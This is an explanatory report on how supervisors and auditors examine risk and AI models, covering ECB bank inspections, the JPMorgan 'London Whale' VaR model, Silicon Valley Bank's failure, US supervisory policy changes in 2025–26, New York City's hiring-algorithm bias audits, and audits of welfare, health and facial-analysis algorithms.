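The inspectors' advantage came from access and local knowledge as well as technical depth. They spent much of their time reading working files and private correspondence, which their access let them obtain, instead of policies and summaries. Two members of each team came from the bank's own province, which helped the team judge the files. An AI examiner might learn as much from engineers' messages about a failed test as from running the test again.

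### On-site inspections and desk reviews

*Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk* (Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, June 2026) comes closer to comparing deep and shallow methods. It covers 81 large euro area banks from 2020 to 2024, when the value of offices and shops fell sharply. The ECB inspected 22 of these banks on site, typically for up to three months. It gave another 15 a targeted review, in which supervisors examined the banks' practices off site and compared them with those of other banks. The remaining 44 received neither.

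The researchers measured each bank's coverage ratio, which is the money it has set aside for losses on commercial property loans divided by the value of the troubled loans. After an on-site inspection, the ratio was on average about 12 percentage points higher than if it had followed the trend at banks that received neither kind of check. The effect reached about 20 points after six quarters and lasted for at least two years. After a desk review, the ratio rose by up to 12 points within two quarters, but the effect then disappeared. The average effect over the whole period was only about 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

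This pattern favours the deeper method, but the two kinds of check differed in more than depth. Inspections usually ended in binding orders, while desk reviews rarely did. Governance, strategy and policy made up 34% of the measures that followed desk reviews, but 15% of those that followed inspections. Two of the 76 measures from desk reviews concerned the money banks set aside for losses, compared with 29 of the 297 from inspections. Someone who reviews governance will tend to order improvements in governance, which may take longer to affect a bank's accounts or may never do so.

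The ECB also chose which banks to inspect according to risk. Banks in the desk reviews had on average €29 billion of commercial property loans, more than twice the average for the banks it inspected. Jo and colleagues adjust for many differences between banks but describe their results as associations, not proof of cause. A higher coverage ratio is more cautious but not necessarily more accurate, since a bank can set aside too much. Two of the three researchers work at the ECB, which has an interest in showing that its inspections succeed.

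Supervisors can sometimes conduct a technical examination remotely. Brazil's central bank uses software to analyse the data that banks report. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik find in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* that when the software prompted supervisors to act, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weak companies. An AI regulator could look for errors in a similar way, at many more firms than it could visit, if lenders regularly sent it data on their predictions and their borrowers' defaults.

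The ECB's figures also help quantify the trade-off between depth and coverage. Inspections led to an average of 13.5 measures per bank and desk reviews to 5.1, so desk reviews would produce more measures if the ECB could carry out at least three for the cost of one inspection. For measures of high or very high severity, the averages were 8.1 and 1.4, so the ECB would need to carry out about six. The study does not report what either method cost. If one inspection cost as much as ten desk reviews, the desk reviews would produce about 14 of these more severe measures and the inspection about eight. However, the banks' improvement after desk reviews lasted only two quarters.

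## Whether process failings warn of trouble: the argument in US bank supervision

The ECB sent teams into banks to recompute their models. For most models, American supervisors have instead asked each bank to have its own experts check them, and have then reviewed whether the bank did so properly, so many of their findings are weaknesses in the bank's procedures. Since 2025 the Federal Reserve has told its examiners to spend less time on procedures that do not threaten a bank's finances. Critics reply that weak procedures are often the first visible sign of such a threat.

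### Experts inside the bank

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The guidance called for banks to keep an inventory of the models they were using or developing, or had recently retired. "Model" covered almost any quantitative method that turned data into estimates, including methods that relied partly on expert judgment.

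The bank also had to validate its models. Validators judged whether a model's design made sense, monitored whether staff were using it as intended, and compared its predictions with what later happened. They generally had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in its approval. The bank reviewed each model at least once a year, and its internal auditors assessed whether the whole system worked.

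The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could find a model's limitations and get them fixed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on competence, incentives and influence. These correspond closely to the probabilities that a defect is found, reported and corrected. A validator without competence misses the defect, one with the wrong incentives doesn't report it, and one without influence reports it to managers who don't fix it.

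SR 11-7 therefore put the technical depth inside the bank. An examiner could read the inventory, ask who had validated a model and what they found, and check whether anyone had acted on it, without recomputing anything. This helps because validators have full access and know the business, and a large bank has far more models than a supervisor could test. But the bank pays the validators, and an examiner who relies on them needs some way of telling good validation from bad.

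### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan Chase had a Model Review Group to do this work in 2012, when its Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion. The office managed about $350 billion of surplus deposits. Its London traders had built up an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies' defaults. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs what happened from nearly 90,000 documents and from recorded telephone calls.

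JPMorgan limited the traders' risk using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose in a given period. The bank calculated VaR by averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. In January 2012 the traders exceeded both their own limit and the bank-wide limit. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million because it expected a new model to lower VaR. It approved the model on 30 January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders then added tens of billions of dollars of derivatives. Under the old model, they would have exceeded their limit continuously from mid-January.

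Part of the fault was a line of arithmetic. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that a spreadsheet measured how much certain rates had changed by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates, when the developer had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the two calculations would give:

intended: (3 − 2) ÷ 2.5 = 40%

actual: (3 − 2) ÷ 5 = 20%

The error probably halved the volatility that the model measured, although the task force could not say how much it lowered the VaR. Someone could find this mistake, like the hypothetical lender's use of 24 instead of 26, only by examining the calculation itself or checking its results against another source.

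The model's origins were also a warning, because the people who wanted a lower risk figure were in charge of producing it. Its developer, Patrick Hagan, worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model before. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he had felt "rushed" by the head of the trading operation, who in December 2011 had proposed cutting the office's risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, more than half of it by changing models. The office's staff may have sincerely believed that the old models overstated its risk, and the bank said the new one was meant to be more accurate.

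The Model Review Group found operational and mathematical problems and asked for plans to fix them. The plans had no deadlines, and nobody completed them. According to the bank's task force, the reviewers had noticed that staff ran the calculation by hand in spreadsheets and that this was prone to error. Yet they did only limited testing against past results, because the office lacked the data for more. The bank would normally have run the old and new models side by side for several months. The subcommittee found no evidence that the reviewers asked why the new model gave such low figures. Hagan, who developed the model, mouthed "wow" when investigators later explained that it had cut the VaR by half.

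The bank's quantitative researchers got much closer to the truth. In early March they calculated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, up from $3.1 billion in January. The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers "look like garbage". The head of the research team replied that the increase came from $33 billion of new positions, and the traders disputed this too. The subcommittee believes that if the office had accepted the result, it could still have avoided its most damaging trades, which it made in the second half of March. The estimate came so close to the final loss partly by luck. The researchers were nonetheless competent and had no obvious reason to flatter the traders, but they lacked influence.

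JPMorgan sent the OCC copies of internal emails about the new model at the time, and the OCC asked no questions. The OCC had to approve models that banks used to calculate their required capital for trading, but not those used only to manage risk internally. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* reports that OCC officials told a Senate hearing in 2013 they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One agreed that the new risk measure should have been a red flag. The OCC had concluded in November 2012 that the bank's management of its VaR models was weak enough to be an "unsafe and unsound" practice.

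The case supports technical examination less than the spreadsheet error suggests. An examiner without mathematical training could have asked why a risk figure had halved in a day while the portfolio was growing, or whether anyone had carried out the validators' plans. Either question might have stopped the model's use, though finding the cause of the drop would still have required someone to examine the spreadsheet. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk, a simple way to choose where to send the experts.

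### Findings without correction at Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors recorded weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), but the bank still failed. It had taken in large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 depositors panicked and withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and the California regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

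Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that month that supervisors had issued six findings in late 2021 about how the bank managed its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. The findings covered its stress tests and its plans for raising cash in an emergency. In May 2022 supervisors issued three more, on weak board oversight, poor risk management and the internal audit function. That summer they lowered the bank's management rating. Interest rate risk did the most damage, but supervisors didn't deliver a finding on it until November 2022, four months before the bank failed.

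When it failed, SVB had 31 open supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to Barr's letter introducing the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The letter also says that when SVB's own models showed too much risk, the bank changed their assumptions, which lowered the measured risk but left most of the real risk in place.

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's board and managers first. It also concluded that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did identify. Barr wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action", as Zahn (2023) reports in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*. An open finding notifies a bank of a problem, but does not by itself make the bank sell bonds or stop growing. In the formula for defects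 removed, supervisors had found and reported many of the defects, but the final probability, that of correction, was close to zero.

The reasons for this restraint are disputed. The review's fourth conclusion, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, was that "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy impeded effective supervision". Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, objects that the review blamed a 2018 loosening of the rules for mid-sized banks when inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises were the more important cause. The review accepted that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) also warns in its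 preface that its staff wrote the review with hindsight and in under seven weeks. These staff had not supervised SVB directly, but they were judging their own institution.

### A higher bar for findings

The Federal Reserve has since told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of "processes, procedures and documentation" that do not threaten a bank's safety, as quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Fed releases new principles for bank supervision* (2025). It sent these principles to staff in October 2025 and published them on 18 November. The OCC and the FDIC proposed a similar rule, and all three agencies aimed to reduce the number of formal criticisms, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Fed Issues New Principles to Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025).

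*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced the original principles in April 2026 and set more precise tests. It limits formal findings on safety grounds to deficiencies that have already caused significant financial harm or would, if left alone, create "a significant probability of significant harm". Examiners may record anything less serious as an observation, which does not bind the bank. Under the memo, a loss would clearly count as significant if, for example, it left the bank short of the "well capitalized" standard or drained a significant amount of cash in a short time.

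Other instructions reduce examiners' own checking. Once a bank's internal auditors have confirmed that it has fixed a problem, examiners should normally rely on them rather than repeat the work. Examiners should close the finding promptly, without testing whether the fix lasts, and open a new one if it doesn't. If a bank discovers a serious deficiency itself and promptly starts to correct it, examiners should usually record an observation. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, judged in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the changes favour banks on balance.

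Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, defended the policy when the Federal Reserve (2025) published the first version, saying that it sharpened supervisors' focus without narrowing it. There is a good argument for this, since examiners have limited time and a bank's managers can attend to only so many findings. The memo also requires examiners to describe each deficiency specifically enough for an ordinary employee to understand what fixing it means, which should reduce findings that depend on an examiner's taste. Supporters could also cite SVB, whose supervisors issued nine findings about liquidity planning, governance and risk management before they issued one about the interest rate risk that was sharply reducing the value of its bonds.

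Critics can cite the same nine findings as an early warning, since supervisors issued six of them more than a year before the bank failed. In October 2026 the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap the higher bar for criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senator was concerned it could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with growing risks from AI. The policy also resembles what SVB's supervisors said had held them back, since it requires more evidence before a formal criticism.

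Materiality is also harder to judge when the weak process is the one that measures risk, because an examiner has to estimate how likely a deficiency is to cause harm and how much. In February 2012, the office's VaR under JPMorgan's approved model was about half the old figure. An examiner who relied on that model would have seen less reason to pursue the unfinished validation plans, although those plans were the reason to distrust it. Under rules like the Federal Reserve's, an examiner might also have recorded only an observation because the bank's reviewers had identified the problems themselves, at least until it became clear that nobody was carrying out the plans. And the $6.2 billion loss was about 0.3% of JPMorgan's $2.4 trillion in assets, so it might not have met either of the memo's examples of significant harm.

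The memo leaves room for judgment. Examiners can take an issue to their superiors if existing tools do not deal with it, and the vice chair can allow exceptions to the tests. Examiners also do not have to rely on internal auditors they have found ineffective. SVB's supervisors had criticised its internal audit in May 2022, so under the memo they might have been free to check the bank's repairs themselves.

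### What ratings predict

American supervisors give each bank an overall rating known as CAMELS, after its components: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Scores run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A bank's processes affect the management score most, and Guynn and Williams instruct examiners not to give that score more weight than the others when they set the overall rating. Whether that is wise depends partly on how well the management score predicts trouble.

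Overall ratings contain useful information, but it goes out of date. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model that used the accounts banks file every quarter. If examiners had not visited a bank for more than two quarters, the model usually predicted its survival better than the rating did. This supports officials who want more attention to financial data, but it also suggests that what examiners learn on their visits is useful while it is recent.

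Ratings also depend on who examines the bank. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used a rule under which federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because both examined the same banks, differences between banks cannot easily explain the gap. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, which suggests that at least some of the stricter ratings were justified. Under the 2026 memo, Federal Reserve examiners are to rely on the state agency's work as far as possible in alternate years. That avoids duplicate work, but the 2014 results suggest that it may also make ratings less accurate.

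Both studies are mainly about the overall rating. They do not show how much extra warning the management score gives an examiner who knows the bank's capital and losses, or whether findings about documentation predict trouble. SVB's 31 open warnings are suggestive, but SVB is a single bank, and people studied it because it failed.

Some invented figures show how both sides could be right. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 banks will get into serious trouble within two years, and that supervisors give a weak management rating to 100 banks, including six of those 10.

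| Management rating | Banks | Later in serious trouble | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Satisfactory | 900 | 4 | 0.4% |

Banks with weak ratings are more than 13 times as likely to get into trouble, so a weak rating is an excellent early warning. Yet 94 of the 100 banks with weak ratings never get into trouble, and their managers will reasonably feel that examiners wasted their time. Some of the 94 may have avoided trouble because the rating made them fix something, and the more often that happens, the less predictive the rating will look. To find out, a researcher would need the agencies' confidential findings, sorted into those about process and those about financial condition, and would have to compare what happened to banks with similar accounts but different findings.

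### The 2026 model guidance and AI

On 17 April 2026, four days before the memo, the agencies also replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but may also apply to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. The attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

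The revised text keeps effective challenge, with much the same emphasis on expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change. It drops the expectation of a review at least once a year, and the timing now depends on the model. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, provided it takes extra care. The text also says that good validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. That is a sensible correction to box-ticking, but it makes the examiner's job harder, because judging rigour takes technical skill, while anyone can check on an organisation chart whether validators report to the traders.

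The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that does not rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. The hypothetical lender's conversion of fortnightly pay is such a calculation. It feeds a credit model, and the guidance still tells banks to consider the quality of a model's inputs. A good validator would therefore check the conversion, but a less careful one could now argue that it falls outside the definition. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 examination guide for credit scoring models.

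The guidance covers older kinds of AI, such as conventional credit scoring models, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for these themselves. They promised to seek public comment soon on how banks manage their models, and on AI in particular. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI agents alone.

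By June 2026, bank examiners had begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure AI systems operate safely.

In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses a recent presidential order's term for AI. The framework's 16 components include testing, monitoring, documentation and independent challenge. The OCC (2026) suggests judging a system by the harm it could do and how much it can do without a person, instead of by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only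 drafts internal documents. This helps a non-specialist decide where to look, but not judge whether a bank's tests of an agent were any good. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. An examiner who finds an agent that nobody has tested properly would therefore still need to tie the problem to an existing rule or an unsafe practice.

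## What audits of hiring, welfare and health algorithms have shown

Few regulators outside banking routinely examine AI models. For AI used by employers, welfare offices and hospitals, the best evidence on technical depth comes from cases where two groups checked the same system, or the same paperwork about it, in different ways. Much of that paperwork comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing these rules in July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

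### What New York's bias audits measure

The required audit is mostly arithmetic. The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-300 Definitions* define a group's selection rate as the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is:

impact ratio = 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

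US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

This is a very limited technical examination, because the auditor recomputes results but does not have to look at the model. The ratio does not show why women did worse, or whether the tool chooses good workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the gap could be due to chance, since selecting 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men gives the same 0.75 as selecting 3,000 of 10,000 women and 4,000 of 10,000 men. The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could pass.

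Audits of tools that score applicants can also miss disparities at the employer's cut-off, because the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rate is 4% for women and 16% for men, a ratio of 0.25.

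In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took them hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules on such tools, but the team published its data and code.

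At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. An earlier study, Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), found that 96% of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because those reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of reports would contain at least one that did. A reader who wants to know whether a tool may disadvantage some group needs the share of audits with at least one low ratio, not the share of all ratios that are low.

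Many audits also used poor data. Employers may pool their applicants with those of other firms that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. If there are too few real applicants, the auditor may use "test data", a term some auditors interpreted very loosely. One audit used random numbers as the applicants' scores, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Neither could show how the tool treated real people. One dashboard used only test data and marked every result green, for "clear", which is a fair example of audit-washing.

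In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* applicants from a group were selected out of *n*, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose a tool advances 36 of 100 women and 40% of men, for a ratio of 0.90, and 50 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would fall to 24% (36 of 150) and the ratio to 0.60. If it advanced them all, the women's rate would rise to 57%, well above the men's. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers accept that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure was 28%.

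### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine employers who break the law, but its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". According to the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the city gave the agency no new resources to make up for this when the law passed.

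In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the agency's work over the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

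The New York State Comptroller's review of Local Law 144 enforcement was a careful process check by people who knew what the rules required. The Comptroller's staff do not appear to have tested any hiring tools, so the review is not good evidence for the value of technical depth. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the staff interviewed officials, read policies, made test calls and reviewed the published audits. They found problems with the quality of those audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly.

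A reviewer who knows how an impact ratio is defined can spot some defects in these audits without access to the model. The ratio should never exceed 1, because its denominator is the highest selection rate of any group. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

The agency had a formal enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. The comparison therefore doesn't separate skill from effort. The Comptroller's 17 cases are also only potential violations, which nobody has confirmed. They concern the audit rules, so a company could correct all of them and still use a tool that advances three women for every four men.

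The agency relied mainly on complaints to decide where to look, and it received few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, rejected applicants would rarely know how a tool had treated other people.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It also promised to consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells Local Law 144 audits, report that the agency declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified.

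The agency has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and money, and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that it will investigate algorithmic decisions more aggressively. The new division's best-known result so far is helping to recover $131.5 million in pay from DoorDash for delivery workers (Law360, *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*). That shows some skill with data, which the agency could also apply to hiring tools.

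Better enforcement will still miss employers who decide that the law does not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An outsider cannot tell how many of the rest broke the law, since some may use no such tool and others may give its output too little weight for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

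### Bias that averages hid

The case of pymetrics, a hiring company, is a better test of technical depth because several groups examined its models with different kinds of access. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position recommends whether the employer should consider them. The company's own researchers reported selection rates across all applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact.

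For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues then obtained the records of about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Their pooled figures agreed with the company's. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers assessed each job separately, as US guidelines do, they found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of the positions with enough data. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them.

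An invented example with two jobs shows how this can happen.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.90 |

Bana describes roughly this pattern in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026). If the models had recommended every group at the rate of the most favoured one, about 40,000 more applications would have advanced. Local Law 144 permits the kind of pooling that conceals such gaps.

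The earlier team examined the models themselves and correctly confirmed that the ones it saw were designed to prevent bias. But a model can meet a fairness constraint on its training data and still treat later applicants unequally. Researchers detected this by separating records of real decisions by job. They needed those records, a form of outside-the-box access, rather than more access to the model. They also needed independence, which they had because the data agreement did not allow pymetrics to edit or veto the research.

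The results are limited because only 40% of applicants gave their race, and the researchers did not test whether the games predict job performance, which would matter in deciding whether a gap was justified. The records also predate enforcement of Local Law 144, so they do not show how current tools behave.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 records from five years. The agency uses commercial software to search for candidates, and its staff then choose whom to recommend to employers. Men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with middling salaries the ratio for women on shortlists was 0.786, just under four-fifths. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

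An auditor who tested only the search software would probably have missed the absence of older people, because the software can rank only the candidates it has. But the records were not enough to determine how far the software was responsible for the other gaps. The vendor did not disclose how it matched candidates to jobs, the agency kept no record of whom the software left out, and staff did not write down why they rejected people. Galdón-Clavell, who works for an audit firm, argues for examining whole systems instead of isolated models. The case supports that, but it also shows that someone still has to examine the model to find the cause of such gaps.

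### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Governments also use AI to decide whom to investigate, and may not know much about their own systems. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City still relied on its agencies to declare which AI tools they used. In the Netherlands, Rotterdam's own audit office, and then journalists, examined the city's welfare-fraud model unusually closely.

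From 2017 Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking benefit rules. People near the top could face an investigation into their finances and private lives. The Rotterdam Court of Audit, an independent municipal body, reviewed the city's use of algorithms in a 2021 report, *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"). The court criticised poor coordination between the developers and the staff who used the results, and the city's failure to check whether algorithms did better than the methods they replaced. It also warned that some of the welfare model's inputs, such as language skills, could lead to biased results. Rotterdam stopped using the model that year.

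The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED later obtained the model file and its training data, and published the results in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' opinions of their appearance. The journalists could change one characteristic of an imaginary recipient at a time, and they found that being a woman, having children or having poor Dutch raised the score. They also found that for some topics the model took into account only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise could count the same as criticism. Experts who reviewed the material thought the model performed little better than random selection.

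The audit office had said that bias was likely, but the journalists could show which people received higher scores and how much each characteristic contributed. The problem with the comments would have been very hard to find without the data and the model. Anyone trying to repair the system or identify people it had wrongly singled out would have needed this detail.

But the audit office's report came two years earlier, and the city had already stopped using the model by the time the journalists published. A credible warning from a public body was enough for the city to suspend it. The audit office relied on some technical knowledge as well as procedures, since its staff knew enough about such models to recognise that language skills could stand in for ethnic background.

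### A health algorithm with the wrong target

American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for extra care, such as more nursing support and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The study used the algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 Black and white patients, along with their medical records and costs.

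At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Among patients whose scores were high enough for the hospital to consider them automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year per Black patient than per white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm correctly predicted lower costs for them and so gave them lower scores.

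An ordinary validation that compared predicted with actual costs could easily have passed this product, because the algorithm would have looked accurate for both groups. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with patients' health. They needed detailed outside data and the medical knowledge to choose a better measure than cost, but not the model's internal workings. Someone who read only the product's description might reasonably have asked why it used cost to represent illness, but only data could show how many patients the choice affected.

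The effect was large. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically considered for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the excess fell to 7,758:

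reduction = (48,772 − 7,758) ÷ 48,772 = 84%

This is unusually good evidence that finding a fault's cause can lead to a remedy, since the same kind of model did much better with a different target. But the test used existing records, so it does not show how many hospitals adopted a corrected version or how many patients received extra care as a result. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools. The rule put some of the duty to look for these faults on the hospitals that buy the tools.

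### Whether anyone fixed the faults

The clearest before-and-after evidence of repair comes from older commercial AI software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

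| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The researchers had only black-box access and no legal power. Yet all three companies they had named released better versions within months, while the two they had not named, Amazon and Kairos, still had high error rates. Publicity is a plausible explanation. The test was easy to understand and repeat, the results embarrassed well-known companies, and the engineers had a specific fault to work on. The comparison is not conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in the first test. The named companies might also have been improving anyway, or might have concentrated on the kind of photographs in the test.

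Whether companies should sell the technology remained in dispute even after error rates fell. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said in 2022 that it would withdraw features that inferred attributes such as sex and emotion. Better accuracy could not have answered critics who objected to the uses themselves.

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to find and fix bias before using a model. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, a system the city built to select welfare applications for investigation. The developers left out sex and nationality and used a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect. When they tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged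 people with a migrant background more often than others. They changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap shrank.

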